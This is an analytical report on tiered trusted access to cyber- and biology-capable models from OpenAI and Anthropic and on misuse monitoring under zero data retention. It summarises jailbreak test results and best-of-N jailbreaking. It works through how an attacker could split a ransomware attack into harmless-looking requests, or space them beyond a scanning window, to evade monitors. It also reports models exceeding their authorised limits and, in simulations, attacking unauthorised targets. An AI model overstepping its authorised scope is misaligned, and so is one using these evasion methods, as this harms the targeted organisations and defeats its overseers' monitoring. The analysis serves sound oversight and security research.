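OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, the default GPT-5.5 either triggered a block or offered something harmless, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live machine. GPT-5.5-Cyber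 built a tool to attack the live machine and tested it on the local server. Nothing in the user's request, as OpenAI printed it, shows that the user had permission to attack that machine, so the example only makes sense if the vetting had already established that permission.

These are single exchanges that OpenAI picked for an announcement, so they explain the levels but don't measure them.

The safeguards under "Daybreak Blue" also vary by model. By late November, according to OpenAI, Blue approval reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but left standard safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, for which customers needed Red. Approved customers have to switch on the relaxed safeguards themselves. OpenAI weighs an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, and a large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

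### What each level still blocks

OpenAI measures how often each version completes security tasks to show customers that the safeguards don't get in their way, but the same numbers also measure how much the safeguards block. The percentages below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), except those for the advanced requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, which come from the August launch post.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol, general | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, general | Astra, Blue |
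|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced attack techniques | 1.5% | 2.0% | Not given in the text | 3.5% |

A proof-of-concept exploit is a small program that shows a flaw is usable. Under Daybreak Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol completes 90% of requests for one, so the model itself rarely refuses, while the general version completes 5%. If Blue differs only in lacking the system-level safeguards, those safeguards stop (90 − 5) / 90, or about 94%, of the requests the model would have completed. For advanced requests, the same calculation gives (2.0 − 1.5) / 2.0, or 25%. On that assumption, system-level safeguards do nearly all the blocking for ordinary exploits, and trained refusals do most of it for advanced techniques.

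The model therefore does little to stop someone with a stolen Blue login from using it to write exploits. Stopping that person depends on customer checks, monitoring and enforcement.

It is not entirely clear which safeguards remain around the model. OpenAI wrote in August that Blue "removes those guardrails", meaning the system-level screening. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published a month earlier, states that the company's vetted programmes keep monitoring in place, along with some blocks specific to each field. Both statements can be true if OpenAI no longer blocks most cyber requests in real time but still reviews the traffic and stops the most dangerous requests.

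Astra's 92% figure for Blue describes a setting that most Blue customers did not have. When OpenAI published it, Astra's first customers had the full production safeguards, and even in late November, Blue approval alone did not relax them.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse most dual-use cyber requests when a stricter setting is on, and it turns that setting on for accounts it considers high-risk. Two people with general access may therefore face different safeguards, and a test with an account not considered high-risk measures only the more lenient setting.

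Strict safeguards hinder legitimate users. GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI admits that this causes friction for benign users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays complaints from security researchers that Blue's limits still put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

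### Attacks on the general version

The two system cards describe several attempts to defeat the safeguards.

| Test | Configuration | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6, July 2026** | | | |
| OpenAI's automated search | Model with its safeguards | Over 700,000 GPU-hours | Best universal jailbreak solved 10.0% of CyberGym tasks, then 0% after fixes |
| Four private companies | Interface that mirrors the product | Over a month | OpenAI fixed all findings before launch; number not given |
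| AI Security Institute (AISI) | Model with its safeguards, whose workings AISI could see | Several rounds; jailbreaks often took hours | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
| **GPT-6 Astra, September 2026** | | | |
| Fixed set of jailbreak prompts | Model without production safeguards | Not given | Refused 91.5% of cyber attacks |
| Adaptive attackers over several turns | Model without production safeguards | Varied number of attempts | More robust than earlier models |
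| OpenAI's automated search | Model with its safeguards | 200,000 GPU-hours in one measured part | New jailbreaks that gave help with exploits; OpenAI added fixes |
| Four private companies | Testing interface with feedback on blocks | Hours not given | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

Each GPU-hour is equivalent to an hour on an A100, an Nvidia processor, so 700,000 of them amount to about 80 years on a single chip. The two totals aren't comparable because the September figure covers only part of the work and leaves out the computing that the attacking models used.

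AISI's findings are the most informative. Some of its jailbreaks got GPT-5.6 to carry out long tasks such as vulnerability discovery and exploit development, apparently without reducing the model's skill. OpenAI reproduced the reported jailbreaks and worked to block them, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. AISI could read the policy that the safety monitor enforces, follow the monitor's reasoning, and see in real time how the classifiers labelled each request. A criminal with the same skill but without this access would probably need longer.

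OpenAI's section on jailbreak testing in the September card has no result from AISI, so it doesn't show whether the institute would have broken Astra's safeguards as quickly as it broke those of GPT-5.6. The private companies found no qualifying jailbreaks, which is encouraging, particularly because they too could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. But a jailbreak qualified only if it did well on two measures, how much forbidden behaviour it unlocked and how much of the model's skill it preserved, and OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got help with exploit development.

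OpenAI reports that its monitor for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of harmful biology material and 80.6% of harmful cybersecurity material in a test set deliberately made harder than average traffic. The monitor is meant to block, among other things, large-scale vulnerability research and chained exploits for users outside the trusted programme. OpenAI gives no separate figure for how much misuse it catches among users inside the programme.

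### Has anyone attacked the relaxed version?

In the safeguards chapters of both cards, every attack on a complete set of safeguards targets the general version. OpenAI publishes no robustness results for Daybreak Blue in those chapters, though it may have run such tests. Some of the published results are still relevant to Blue.

Test results for the full set of safeguards are more likely to apply to trusted access when the safeguards fail than when they hold. A jailbreak that gets past all the safeguards will usually get past a smaller number of them, so AISI's results also suggest weaknesses in trusted access. Fixes may not apply there, because OpenAI used the private companies' findings to strengthen its "policy and system level" safeguards, and Blue removes system-level screening from GPT-5.6 Sol.

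In the automated search, GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on CyberGym, a benchmark on which models try to reproduce known vulnerabilities. With blocking switched off, it solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The model evidently rarely refuses these tasks, so the blocking must account for the drop to 10.0% and then to zero. A Blue customer who doesn't face that blocking doesn't need the jailbreak for such tasks. OpenAI intends this, because reproducing a known vulnerability is ordinary defensive work.

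For requests that the model itself refuses, the closest published evidence is OpenAI's test with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, run on the model without its production safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% of the cyber attacks (95% confidence interval 53.9% to 64.1%), so about four in ten succeeded. When nobody tried to evade the refusals, the same model under Blue completed only 2.0% of the advanced requests. The two tests used different requests, so we can't attribute the whole difference to evasion, but it does suggest that the 2.0% is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed.

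The 59.0% probably makes GPT-5.6 Sol look worse than it is, because OpenAI's attacking models wrote the prompts to beat earlier GPT models. The 91.5% may make Astra look somewhat better than it is, because OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks using data from the attacking model that wrote half the prompts. The other half came from an attacking model that supplied no training data.

At 91.5%, a persistent attacker could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would all fail with a probability of 0.915<sup>10</sup>, or about 41%, so the attacker would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests are much better protected than others, and the monitoring system may detect repeated attempts. OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers is designed to account for persistence by counting a series of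 attempts as a success for the model only if every one fails.

OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes stolen accounts of trusted users and trusted users who go beyond their approved scope. These are the threats to expect in a vetted tier, but the card's safeguards chapter reports no attack results for either.

### The separately trained models

In May, OpenAI could argue that GPT-5.5-Cyber was essentially GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, because it had trained the model mainly to be more permissive and did not intend the first preview to be much more capable. CyberMaterial reports that an update soon afterward went to about 30 partners and raised the model's CyberGym score from 81.8% to 85.6%.

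That argument doesn't work for later variants. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at finding unknown vulnerabilities and chaining exploits together. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to a CyberScoop report summarised by The Vanguard USA. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that the model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also helped OpenAI develop exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", a level above its rating for GPT-5.6-Cyber. These are OpenAI's own results, and outside verification has been limited.

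OpenAI has made the variants much more permissive. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the advanced requests, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. In one example, a user asked for a tool that bypasses the prompts protecting a Mac's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue refused. The launch post for GPT-5.6-Cyber does not report any attack on the remaining safeguards.

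For that model, OpenAI lists identity checks, account security, monitoring, restrictions to approved uses and legal attestations as its main controls. It acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk "whether from misuse or misalignment". When the model came out, OpenAI was still working on better monitoring, which it planned to introduce over the following weeks.

OpenAI added monitoring specific to cyber tasks to GPT-6 Cyber, along with checks on whether the model's behaviour matches what the user has authorised and limits on requests that could severely harm essential services. By default, API requests have to come from approved networks, which would make a stolen key much less useful to an outsider. OpenAI also published a separate system card with the model (linked from its *GPT‑6 Cyber*), so customers no longer have to infer everything from the card for Astra.

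One result shows why evidence on the variants themselves is valuable. Without the safety instructions that OpenAI adds in deployment, GPT-5.6-Cyber exceeded the limits it had been given in 5.51% of graded runs, compared with 0.07% for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's August launch post for GPT-5.6-Cyber did not include the 5.51% figure, although customers were already getting the model. The improvement is large, but the test only measures whether the model stays within the limits it is given. If a thief falsely tells the model that a bank has authorised an attack, the model can help with the attack without exceeding those limits.

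AISI's published tests of Astra have a similar limitation. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI asked the model to complete a cyber evaluation with the cyber classifiers turned off, to see what it would attempt. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on.) In the simulations, Astra attacked unauthorised targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. The classifiers are designed to block such activity, so an honest vetted customer who gets weaker ones may also lose some protection against the model's own mistakes. But nobody in the simulations was trying to defeat a safeguard.

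AISI also disabled the cyber safeguards for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which tested whether the models could break into a realistic company network with no deliberately planted weakness. Both did. The institute warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, but as a measure of capability they show that Astra is strong enough for its safeguards to matter.

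### Where OpenAI sees less

Vetted access depends heavily on monitoring, and OpenAI can't monitor every customer equally well. With Astra, it introduced a system that checks for signs that the model is acting outside the user's instructions. OpenAI doesn't apply this system to Astra in Chat Completions, one of its interfaces for developers, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. In the newer Responses API, customers can send requests that leave no lasting conversation record. OpenAI still checks these requests individually, but it can't link them into one history or automatically pause the conversation.

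OpenAI describes those gaps in the system that looks for misbehaviour by the model. A separate monitor scans all conversations for misuse. Difficulty connecting requests would also make misuse harder to detect, because OpenAI's threat model includes users who spread a harmful project over several sessions, accounts and products, with each step looking acceptable by itself.

OpenAI requires Daybreak customers with zero data retention to set up an additional arrangement called Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. Because OpenAI has promised not to keep these customers' data, it can't always explain in detail why it paused a conversation.

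Some vetted customers use the models through another company. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers, carries GPT-5.6 Sol under Daybreak Blue and GPT-5.6-Cyber under Daybreak Red. On the help page that lists them, OpenAI doesn't explain who monitors this traffic or how much of it OpenAI can see. OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak access or build it into products for their own users, so in principle unknown users should not get access through an approved customer.

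### OpenAI's programme for biology

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research, which grew out of an earlier scheme, Life Science Special Access, is open to organisations after OpenAI checks the institution and reviews how it plans to use the model. For everyone else, the misuse monitor blocks help that could make risky laboratory work easier, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus or improving a method for growing a toxin. Approved organisations can get some of this help from the ordinary models, but OpenAI keeps monitoring these organisations and doesn't allow the highest-risk categories of help.

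There is less evidence about this programme than about Daybreak. OpenAI gives no completion rates for approved biology organisations in the safeguards chapters of its July and September cards, so readers can't tell how much more the models do for these organisations after approval.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the biology safeguards on a guarded version of Astra. The safeguards stopped 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought the model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and let through 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. The card describes this as a test of the safeguarded configuration, not of the exemptions that approved researchers receive. In its earlier assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio cautioned that answers that get through can differ a lot in how dangerous they are.

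Trained refusals matter more where the monitor has been relaxed. On OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of attacks seeking high-risk biological help, compared with 97.3% for Astra. As in the cyber test, the prompts were built to beat earlier models, so 5.8% is not an estimate of everyday performance. It does mean that a jailbreak was available for most of the tested requests if no other safeguard stopped them. For an approved organisation using GPT-5.6 Sol, protection therefore depended heavily on the remaining blocks on the most dangerous requests, and the July card reports no separate test of those blocks.

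### Comparing developers

Google also restricts its most capable cyber configuration. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a note by the technology analyst firm Futurum Group, lists vetted defenders' access to Google's Flash Cyber model alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes. Futurum argues that businesses buying off the shelf now get less cyber capability than the developers know their models have.

The table compares public information about the relaxed tiers. "Not checked" means that the developer may or may not have published the information.

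| Developer | Relaxed tier offered | Coverage results published | Robustness results published | Outside test of that tier published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos, for cyber and biology partners | Yes, for the model without classifiers | Scripted conversations; jailbreak campaigns targeted Fable or Opus | Capability only |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Yes | Completion rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra | Only for trained refusals, without other safeguards | None in the safeguards chapters of the two cards |
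| OpenAI, GPT-5.6-Cyber | Yes, under Daybreak Red | Completion rate | None in the launch post | None in the launch post |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Yes, under Daybreak Red | System card not checked | System card not checked | System card not checked |
| OpenAI, biology | Yes, for vetted organisations | General version only | General version and trained refusals only | None in the safeguards chapters of the two cards |
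| Google | Flash Cyber, for vetted defenders | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Meta | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| xAI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Microsoft | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

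## How well can misuse be detected when an enterprise's data is not retained?

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and Anthropic's *API and data retention* describe zero data retention (ZDR) for API customers. Safeguards that act while the model is answering work as usual under ZDR, but the developer doesn't keep most of the records it would need to detect misuse later.

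### What ZDR removes and what it leaves

Without data retention, trained refusals still work because they are part of the model, and classifiers can check each request and answer. Classifiers can also detect requests that gradually become more explicit within one conversation, since the customer's software normally resends the earlier messages with each new one. If the user starts a new conversation or switches accounts, the classifiers cannot use the earlier messages.

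Some information is still kept under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag them. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report. For other kinds of misuse, OpenAI's systems return a signal indicating the type of activity, without the content.

These traces help against some repeated attacks. One example in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of working, the probability that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. A developer could catch this attacker under ZDR by counting flags if the failed attempts set off a classifier. If the model refuses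 them and nothing flags them, the developer has no stored attempts to examine.

ZDR also does not cover all enterprise use. At Anthropic, it excludes the ordinary chat interfaces of the Team and Enterprise plans. It also excludes batch jobs, which Anthropic keeps for 29 days, and Claude Managed Agents, whose transcripts remain until the customer deletes them. ZDR customers can still use the excluded API features, but ZDR does not apply to that data. An attacker who has read the documentation can avoid these features and the records they leave.

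In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention (ZDR) by default on its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, to help it find attacks that span many requests. It began keeping prompts and outputs from Fable and Mythos for 30 days. By default, Anthropic staff can't read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Customers could keep ZDR for other models, or turn on retention in only one workspace (a separate compartment of their account). An attacker with access to several workspaces could therefore use Fable only for the hardest steps and do the rest with a weaker model under ZDR.

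The 30-day rule soon had exceptions. On 1 September, Anthropic announced a replacement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it was ready. The public beta opened on 23 November, so some enterprises could use Fable for up to 12 weeks without the stored traffic that Anthropic considered necessary for detecting the most sophisticated misuse. Classifiers still checked individual requests, but such misuse is meant to get past them.

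### An attack made of ordinary requests

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave at a press briefing. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in another conversation, about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like research, but together they may suggest a planned break-in.

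We can extend the example to a working week. Suppose a thief has stolen an employee's login at an insurer and sends one request a day:

1. On Monday, he asks which versions of a file-transfer program have a publicly known flaw.
2. On Tuesday, he asks how companies usually set up remote access to their servers.
3. On Wednesday, he asks what activity a popular security tool records by default.
4. On Thursday, he asks for a script that compresses and encrypts a large folder.
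5. On Friday, he asks for help with a firm but polite letter demanding payment.

An IT department might send any of the first four requests, and an accounts department might send the fifth, so a classifier that blocked any of them would frustrate many legitimate users. But someone who read all five in order might suspect that the user is preparing to steal data and demand a ransom.

A simple calculation shows how the evidence builds up. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning such an attack, and that each of these requests is ten times as common among attackers as among other users. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, then

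odds of an attack after *n* requests = (1 / 100,000) × 10<sup>*n*</sup>

After one request, the odds that the sender is an attacker are 1 to 10,000, so blocking everyone who sent it would stop about 10,000 innocent users for each attacker. After all five requests, the odds are even. A system that checks each request separately can't improve on odds of 1 to 10,000, however good its classifier is.

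The even odds are too high for a real company, because the requests aren't independent. A security employee might send the first four in the same week for good reasons. Monitoring across requests can find the pattern, but someone may still have to work out who the user is and what the work is for. The insurer is better placed to do this than the developer.

Real attacks can involve much more than five questions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* cites an operation, described in Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The operation targeted about 50 organisations.

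### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's replacement for central retention, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage.

1. The customer sends a request, and the usual real-time safeguards apply.
2. The system writes an encrypted record to the customer's storage. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning. The system then deletes its temporary copies.
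3. The record stays there for 30 days. The customer controls the encryption keys, access policies and audit logs.
4. Automated systems scan the stored traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials.
5. If the software finds something, it creates an alert for the customer's security team.
6. The team investigates and reports back to Anthropic.

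Anthropic calls the alert a "Safety Case". It resembles a ticket in a security team's queue, whereas Clymer and colleagues use the term for an argument that a system is safe. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the alert contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of flagged transcripts, but no prompts or answers. The customer can retrieve it from storage or through an API and feed it into its existing security software.

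It's not entirely clear how often the scans take place. Anthropic says they cover a "rolling window" of traffic, while Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports "occasional 15-minute scans" by Anthropic software that the cloud service runs. Fifteen minutes seems to be the length of a scan, but it's unclear from that description how many hours pass between scans or how much of the 30 days each one covers.

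Accounts of what Anthropic learns also differ in emphasis. In September, the company stressed that flags go directly to the customer and that its own staff don't need to review anything. In November, its head of safeguards for frontier models told Metz that Anthropic gets an alert too but can't open the related data. Abdullahi likewise reports that Anthropic receives monitoring metadata.

It is also unclear what the customer's investigators can read. Exame, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the records are in a protected format that the customer's team can't read directly, while Abdullahi says the team reviews the flagged transcripts. Both accounts could be right if the team uses the ID numbers to find the conversations in the customer's own logs. In that case, a customer that keeps poor logs would have little to investigate.

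Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options that customers have to choose, and Anthropic says that none of them changes how the model behaves. EFS also leaves out some features, including batch results, uploaded files and Managed Agents sessions, so a customer can't assume it covers a long-running agent just because it covers ordinary API requests. Anthropic stores data for the excluded features in other ways, so they may still be monitored.

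### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026, about two weeks before Anthropic announced EFS. OpenAI already checked individual interactions, and Private Safety Processing adds a check across related ones. Early customers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Next Web.

In a zero-data-retention (ZDR) deployment, the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was developing a second option, in which it stores the content but the customer controls the encryption keys and OpenAI staff have no copy. In both arrangements, automated systems look across interactions for patterns that may be signs of a human attacker, such as repeated attempts to get around safeguards, or of a model that keeps acting after a user has told it to stop.

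When the system finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records and, if it wants to appeal, share the relevant content with OpenAI.

The two systems are similar in many respects, but they differ in what the developer does after an alert.

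| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI under the second option |
| Who controls the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What scans it | Anthropic's automated systems, which the cloud provider runs on some platforms | OpenAI's automated systems |
| How often | "Occasional" scans; interval not given | Not given in the August preview |
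| How long records last | 30 days | Not given in the August preview |
| What the developer receives | An alert and monitoring metadata, without content | Category and severity, without content |
| Who investigates | The customer, which reports back | The customer, which may share content with OpenAI |
| Who decides on action | The customer decides how to respond; Anthropic's own powers are less clear | OpenAI decides on enforcement |

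Under OpenAI's approach, the company can still suspend the account if the customer itself is dishonest or its security team ignores the alert, but it must act without seeing what happened. OpenAI can't tell from a category and a severity rating whether the insurer's user is a thief or a security employee, so it has to trust its software or wait for the customer to explain.

Anthropic relies more on the customer's investigation. This should work well if someone has stolen an employee's login, since the employer has a strong reason to find the thief. It should work less well if the person abusing the model also manages the customer's alerts. Anthropic's own alert provides some protection in that case, because Anthropic could ask questions if a customer dismissed all ten of the serious alerts it received.

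Storing records separately may also make it harder to connect the parts of an attack spread across customers. Suppose the thief splits his five requests between the insurer's account and a stolen account at a law firm. With central retention, a developer could search both sets of records together. If each customer's records are stored separately, software that scans one customer at a time would cover only part of the attack in each scan. The developer could compare alerts from the two companies, but only if each part was suspicious enough to trigger one. The public descriptions of EFS and Private Safety Processing don't explain how far either system can link activity across customers.

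### Can software read what employees can't?

Both systems depend on software reading the content, since software can't find patterns in records it can't decrypt. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an analysis published in early September by the education company DeepLearning.AI, therefore distinguishes between hiding data from employees and hiding it from a company's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to hide it from employees, but according to the analysis, neither had explained how its software would gain access to the protected data.

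Confidential computing and remote attestation can limit this access. Tetali discusses both in a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Confidential computing processes data inside a protected part of a computer, which is meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading it. Remote attestation lets a customer check which software is running there. A bank could use both to confirm that the scanner is the program it agreed to and sends out alerts but no prompts.

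Tetali leads a team at OpenAI that builds privacy infrastructure, but OpenAI's August post doesn't specify whether Private Safety Processing uses these methods. He also lists unsolved problems, including software updates and appeals. Updates are difficult because a scanner has to change as attackers learn, and after each change the customer must decide again whether to trust it. If the customer insists on several weeks of review, its scanner will be several weeks out of date.

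OpenAI is also testing "private inference", which, according to Metz, would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its models process them. Any classifier would then need to run in the same protected environment as the model. Otherwise individual requests would go unscreened, in addition to the loss of stored history.

### What is known about performance?

Neither company appears to have published a detection rate for monitoring across requests. The closest figures are for other safeguards. Anthropic reported a drop in false positives for Fable 5.1 in the classifiers that block requests in real time. OpenAI's detection rates for its GPT-5.6 misuse monitor don't measure how often Private Safety Processing would connect five harmless-looking requests.

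OpenAI planned to publish a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing in September 2026. There is no clear public trace of it, so the public can't yet use it to judge how well the system works. OpenAI may have published it without attracting attention, or given it only to customers. The system was in use by late November, when Daybreak customers with zero data retention needed it to use GPT-6 Cyber.

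**False alarms.** We need false-alarm rates as well as detection rates, because customers have to investigate the alerts and may start to ignore them if most are false. A bank might have a million conversations a month, ten of which belong to a real attack. If a monitor flags nine of those ten but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless conversations, the bank gets about 1,000 false alerts, and fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. At 15 minutes each, the false alerts take about 250 hours to review. If the monitor still catches nine of the ten attack conversations but flags only one in 100,000 harmless ones, there are about ten false alerts, and nearly half of all alerts are real.

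Neither company has published figures that would show which of these is closer to the truth. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that there were few details on how OpenAI's system would handle false positives when the company previewed it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to staff the alert queue under EFS.

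Stopping misuse after the first suspicious request takes time because the scanner has to run, someone has to read the alert, and that person has to cut off the attacker. The only published deadline comes at the end of this process. According to Abdullahi, customers on Anthropic's own platform have seven calendar days to review the flagged transcripts and respond.

A competent security team would disable a stolen login long before the deadline, but a slower one could leave the thief with access for a week. Anthropic could reduce the damage by suspending the account when it gets its own alert, but the announcement doesn't say whether it would do this before hearing from the customer.

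**Patient attackers.** The longer the scanning window, the further apart an attacker must space his requests to keep them from being examined together. Suppose the thief sends his five requests 12 days apart instead of one a day. A 30-day window would contain at most three of them, so in the earlier calculation the odds of an attack would reach only 1 to 100. A one-week window would contain at most one, which is no better than screening requests separately. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic hadn't disclosed the length of the window.

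Even a short window would slow this attacker, because his preparations would take 48 days instead of five. In Clymer and colleagues' model, safeguards are meant to cause this kind of delay. But the attacker could use the wait to attack other companies, so delaying each attack would not necessarily reduce the total harm by much.

**Tests by attackers and outsiders.** The DeepLearning.AI analysis found in early September that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. More than 100 customers advised Anthropic on EFS, and Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated it in private testing. Their involvement is good evidence that large companies can accept the privacy terms. But the testers may have checked that the logs arrive and the keys work without trying to hide an attack from the scanner, and the accounts of the private testing include no detection results.

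Anthropic could run such a test with the attacks that Trajectory Labs split into harmless-looking pieces for Fable 5.1. To test coverage, it could spread those pieces over several sessions and accounts, mix them with ordinary business traffic, and record how many attacks led to a Safety Case and how soon. It could then test robustness by letting the testers try again with knowledge of the alerts.

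For now, there is also no published way to compare EFS with the central retention it replaces. Anthropic's reviewers could access flagged conversations under its 30-day rule, but the company's retention page doesn't report how many attacks this uncovered. From what is public, EFS might be nearly as good, or even better if customers understand their own traffic well.

### Claude and GPT models on other companies' clouds

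Many enterprises buy models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of directly from the developer. They may then learn little about who runs the safeguards from the developer's contract or the model's name. Even within Amazon's cloud, customers can use Claude through either Claude Platform on AWS, which is Anthropic's own service on Amazon's infrastructure, or Amazon Bedrock, which is Amazon's marketplace for models from several developers.

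The table combines Anthropic's data-retention pages with Help Net Security's account of the November beta. A data processor is a company that handles data on a customer's behalf.

| Route to Claude | Data processor | Data under the 30-day rule | Who operates EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform | Anthropic | Anthropic handles it | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic handles it | Anthropic |
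| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Stays in Amazon's cloud | Amazon |
| Google Cloud | Google | Stays in Google's cloud | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Customer turns on retention for an Azure subscription | Not yet available at the start of the beta |

Anthropic's rules for Covered Models also apply on third-party clouds, so a customer can't avoid the retention requirement by buying Fable from Amazon. But this doesn't show that the safeguards work equally well on every platform. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the whole EFS data flow stays in the cloud provider's environment. This is good for privacy, but the provider, not Anthropic, has to keep the scanner running, install updates and make sure that alerts reach the right people.

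Fable's real-time safeguards include a probe that reads the model's internal activations, so a cloud provider that serves the model on its own machines needs working copies of both the probe and the classifier there. An outdated copy could leave one cloud with a vulnerability that Anthropic has already fixed on its own platform.

Customers can change some of these arrangements. Under EFS they can choose fully automated review, which removes Anthropic's human reviewers, and they can move the records to their own storage. Neither choice turns off the real-time safeguards. Some customers can also get fewer refusals through vetted access, which OpenAI extends to Bedrock. Each cloud provider's terms determine whether customers can have that provider's own filters or abuse monitoring changed. Anthropic refers Bedrock and Google Cloud customers to those providers' documentation on data retention.

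The same gap exists for OpenAI's models. Neither OpenAI's Daybreak help page nor its August post on Private Safety Processing explains who monitors models resold through other clouds. OpenAI and Amazon may have set out the details in their contract, but a customer or researcher can't tell from these two pages which company would notice if someone misused a Daybreak login on Bedrock.

Published tests do little to settle these questions. As far as Anthropic and OpenAI describe them, the attacks on Fable and the GPT models targeted the developers' own products or special test interfaces, not copies served by a cloud provider. Trained refusals should still be much the same wherever the same weights run, and a jailbreak that exploits a weakness in the model will probably work however the model is accessed. Classifier results apply to the cloud copies only if the provider runs the same version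 with the same settings.

A developer could check this fairly easily by sending the same few thousand harmful and harmless requests through each route on the same day and publishing the share that each route blocked. Large differences would reveal a missing or outdated safeguard. Similar results would make it reasonable to apply much of the existing robustness evidence to the cloud versions, although monitoring across requests would still need a separate test.

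### Government deployments

Anthropic is fairly candid about the limits of monitoring on systems that other organisations run. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it rates monitoring of third-party deployments as only a weak mitigating factor and acknowledges "limited visibility into government use".

A government agency that limits what the developer can see may still keep detailed logs and have its own security staff review them, perhaps more strictly than most companies do. It may also have good reasons for the limits, since sending analysts' prompts from a classified network to the developer for review could itself be a serious security breach.

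But the developer then can't confirm how well the agency's monitoring works. This matters most if the misuse is official policy. An agency's security team might quickly catch an employee who uses the model to spy on a former romantic partner, but it is unlikely to report surveillance that its own leadership has ordered, even if the contract with the developer forbids it.

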